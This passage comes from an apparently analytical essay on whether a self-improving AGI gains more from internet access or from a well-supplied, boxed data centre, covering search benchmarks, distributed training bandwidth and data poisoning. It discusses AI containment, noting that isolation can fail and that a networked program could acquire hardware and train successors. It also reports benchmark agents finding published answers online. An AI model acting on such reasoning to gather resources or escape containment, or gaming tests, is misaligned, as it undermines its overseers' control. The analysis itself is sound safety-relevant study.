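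*Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, allows internet access on the grounds that searching the literature is essential to research. That is a reasonable view of how scientists work, but the benchmark did not test it by turning access off.

All these tests concern published information, much of which the models had probably seen in training. None measured what an agent could achieve by renting computers, hiring people or running experiments in the outside world, which are the gains Hall and Turchin had in mind.

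### New facts and tests against the world

Search helps far more when the answer is newer than the model. In 2023, Tu Vu and colleagues at Google wrote a set of questions, many of them about current facts such as who holds a certain record. Adding web search results to the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy by more than 30 percentage points. Cole and colleagues saw a similar effect while checking their copy of the web. A model that forecast 150 events using pages written before a cutoff date did about as well as prediction market prices. It did better than the market when some later pages were accidentally included.

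Language also changes. In 2021, Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues at DeepMind found that language models get worse at predicting text the longer after their training data it was written, and that making the model larger does not solve the problem. Updating the model with recent text reduced the decline. A sealed machine's knowledge of the world would go out of date in the same way, however much it improved its software, though its mathematics would not.

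A machine might compensate by inferring more from the data it has. Yudkowsky claimed in the essay *That Alien Message* (2008) that a superintelligence watching a video of a falling apple would think of general relativity as a possible explanation by the third frame. It might well do so, but many other theories would also fit three frames, so it would need further observations to choose between them, as the information bounds imply.

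Cole and colleagues also measured how badly tests that cover only familiar conditions can mislead an agent. In 21 of their tasks, they scored the finished work on both the cases the agents had been able to practise on and hidden cases. Scores were 18 points higher on the practice cases. When asked afterwards to estimate the difference, the agents predicted about 5.5 points.

The gap was much larger where the hidden cases came from different conditions. One task was to detect faulty bearings from a machine's vibrations, and the hidden cases came from machines the agents had no data on. Another was to fill in the parts of satellite images covered by clouds, and the hidden cases came from other regions. Practice scores were 67 and 70 points too high, while the agents expected a gap of only 15 to 18. On the bearings task, every solution got a perfect practice score, so the agents could not tell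 which was best.

Cole and colleagues gave agents an extra hour on finished work from two other tasks. They told half of the agents to check every change against the practice cases and to keep the old version if nothing did better. These agents scored no higher on the hidden cases than the others did.

A sealed machine that improves itself would be in a similar position, since all its practice cases come from before it was sealed. It could still make progress, because a misleading score can be good enough for choosing between versions. Across the 21 tasks, picking the attempt with the best practice score out of eight achieved about half the gain of a perfect choice. A networked system can do better than that only if it tests its work under new conditions, which a connection allows it to do through users or hired laboratories, for example. Even a faster mind would have to wait for the results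 of these experiments because, as Turchin observes, some processes in the world run at a fixed speed.

### Training over ordinary internet links

The most obvious thing network access could give an AGI is more computers. They are easy to use for separate jobs, such as testing a thousand versions of a program. Training one large model on computers in different places is much harder, because the computers have to keep exchanging updates to the model.

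Epoch AI works through an example with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. Suppose that many computers each hold a copy of the model and train it on different data. After every step, each computer has a proposed change for every weight. It sends these changes out and receives the combined changes from all the computers. If each change is a 32-bit number, the traffic for one computer is

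2 × 671 billion × 32 ≈ 4.3 × 10¹³ bits

At a typical home upload speed of about 60 million bits a second, one exchange takes a little over eight days. Training on DeepSeek-V3's data would require about 235,000 steps with one exchange each, so the exchanges alone would take more than 5,000 years.

The main remedy is to exchange less often. In DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, each computer trains its own copy of the model for H steps, then sends only the total change in each weight. The method averages these changes, updates the shared model and sends the new version to every computer. This cuts the number of exchanges by a factor of H. The next table applies this to the same example and adds a commercial link that carries 10 billion bits a second.

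| Steps between exchanges | Number of exchanges | Exchange time, home link | Exchange time, fast link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 235,000 | 5,300 years | 32 years |
| 30 | 7,800 | 180 years | 1.1 years |
| 100 | 2,350 | 53 years | 4 months |
| 500 | 470 | 11 years | 23 days |

Sending each change as 4 bits instead of 32 would also cut the 11 years in the bottom row to about 16 months. Home computers would still be unsuitable because 671 billion weights take up far more memory than any of them has, although other methods can split one model across several machines.

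Exchanging less often keeps the chips busier but can make the model worse. The copies drift apart between exchanges, and *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that this makes them harder to combine well. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) shows the trade-off on slow links with eight groups of chips. With an exchange every 100 steps, the chips were busy 36% of the time and the model reached a perplexity of about 19. With one every 1,000 steps, they were busy 85% of the time, but perplexity was 28, which is much worse. The original DiLoCo experiments found only a small drop in quality with as many as 500 steps between exchanges, so the effect varies a lot with the set-up.

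The method also gets less efficient as more computers join. Epoch AI reports that going from one group of chips to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If that pattern continued, training with 10,000 groups would need about six times as much compute as training in one place.

Real training runs show the approach works at a moderate scale. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion weights over ordinary internet connections. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then exchanged updates for an average of 70 seconds, so the chips were computing about 94% of the time. The software sent only the largest changes and rounded them heavily, which made the messages 146 times smaller. The finished model did about as well on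 standard tests as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre in 2023 on almost twice as much text.

A model that only matches a three-year-old one is still far behind the frontier. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest ordinary runs. It thought that much larger internet runs were technically feasible, but that such projects were unlikely to gather enough chips to catch up this decade.

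Reinforcement learning suits a network better because most of the work is generating attempts at a problem, which computers can do separately. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to improve a model with 32 billion weights. The machines could work with a version of the model that was a few steps out of date, so they did not have to wait for each other.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) describes a newer design for training across distant data centres, which needs less bandwidth and copes better with hardware failures. Large companies can use such methods to connect their own sites, but Epoch AI does not expect them to train over the public internet, since they can afford more efficient data centres. By the same reasoning, a networked AGI with money to spend would usually do better to rent one large data centre than to connect thousands of scattered machines.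 Training a successor there would mostly use the fast links inside the building.

### What a connection costs

Information from a network may be wrong, and some of it is deliberately false. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues calculated in 2023 that an attacker could have corrupted 0.01% of a popular collection of 400 million images for about $60. A growing share of online text also comes from AI models, which brings back the risk of training on unfiltered model output. A networked system therefore has to use compute to check what it receives.

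Contributions from strangers also need checking. In the Covenant-72B run, an average of 24 participants submitted work each round, and the model used contributions from 17. The software tested a sample of the contributions by measuring whether each one made the model better or worse at predicting text. It also checked for participants who had copied others or had not trained on their assigned data, and it capped the size of every change so that no single participant could dominate. Some of the rejected work may have been good, since the run accepted at most 20 contributions per round.

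Network access can also spoil the tests a system uses to measure its own improvement. *DoGBench* blocks internet access, but in 26 of 85 runs of an earlier version that allowed it, the agent found the published answer to its task. A self-improving system that tested its successors on public problems might select those best at finding answers online and wrongly count this as a gain in ability. *OWE-Bench* used a copy of the web that predated the tasks' public release, and searches for solutions found nothing.

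Searching also takes time and can mislead an agent. In Cole and colleagues' review of 363 runs that used the web, material from the web clearly improved the final work in 72 and never made it worse. But in three other runs, the agent spent at least two hours on an idea from the web that it later gave up.

A system can lose rented resources if a provider raises its price, breaks down or closes the account, and spreading work over many providers exposes it to more of these failures. A system with its own chips and data depends on fewer outside suppliers, although it still needs electricity and someone to replace broken parts.

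### A well-supplied box

A supplied data centre can avoid many of these drawbacks and keep most of the benefits. Its chips are close together, and the links between Nvidia's B200 chips carry about 1.8 terabytes a second, so the exchange that would take eight days over a home connection takes about three seconds. Its operators can filter data before they bring it in, keep test questions away from the system being tested, and run experiments that the system designs. Turchin likewise expects a young AI to improve faster if it cooperates with people.

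The operators would add delay, but this may not matter much. If they deliver a fresh copy of the web once a week, new information waits three or four days on average. If each successor takes three months to train and test, that adds only about 4% to a cycle. The delay would matter far more to a system that improved itself several times a day, or to one that learned by talking to millions of users and adjusting to each reply, because operators cannot carry that many messages by hand.

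The operators of a boxed system might also supply too little. A networked system can look for whatever it turns out to need, but a boxed one has to ask its operators, who must understand the request, agree to it and pay for it. A badly supplied data centre would be little better off than a sealed machine. Isolation can also fail, and conclusions about a boxed system no longer apply once it gains a connection.

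How quickly new chips, data and test results reach a data centre therefore matters more than whether it has a network connection. A networked program with no money and a slow connection could look up recent facts, but it might have less compute for research than a sealed machine with 10,000 chips. Both would face the limits that the growth models set for fixed hardware, but the networked program would face them only until it found a way to pay for more hardware.
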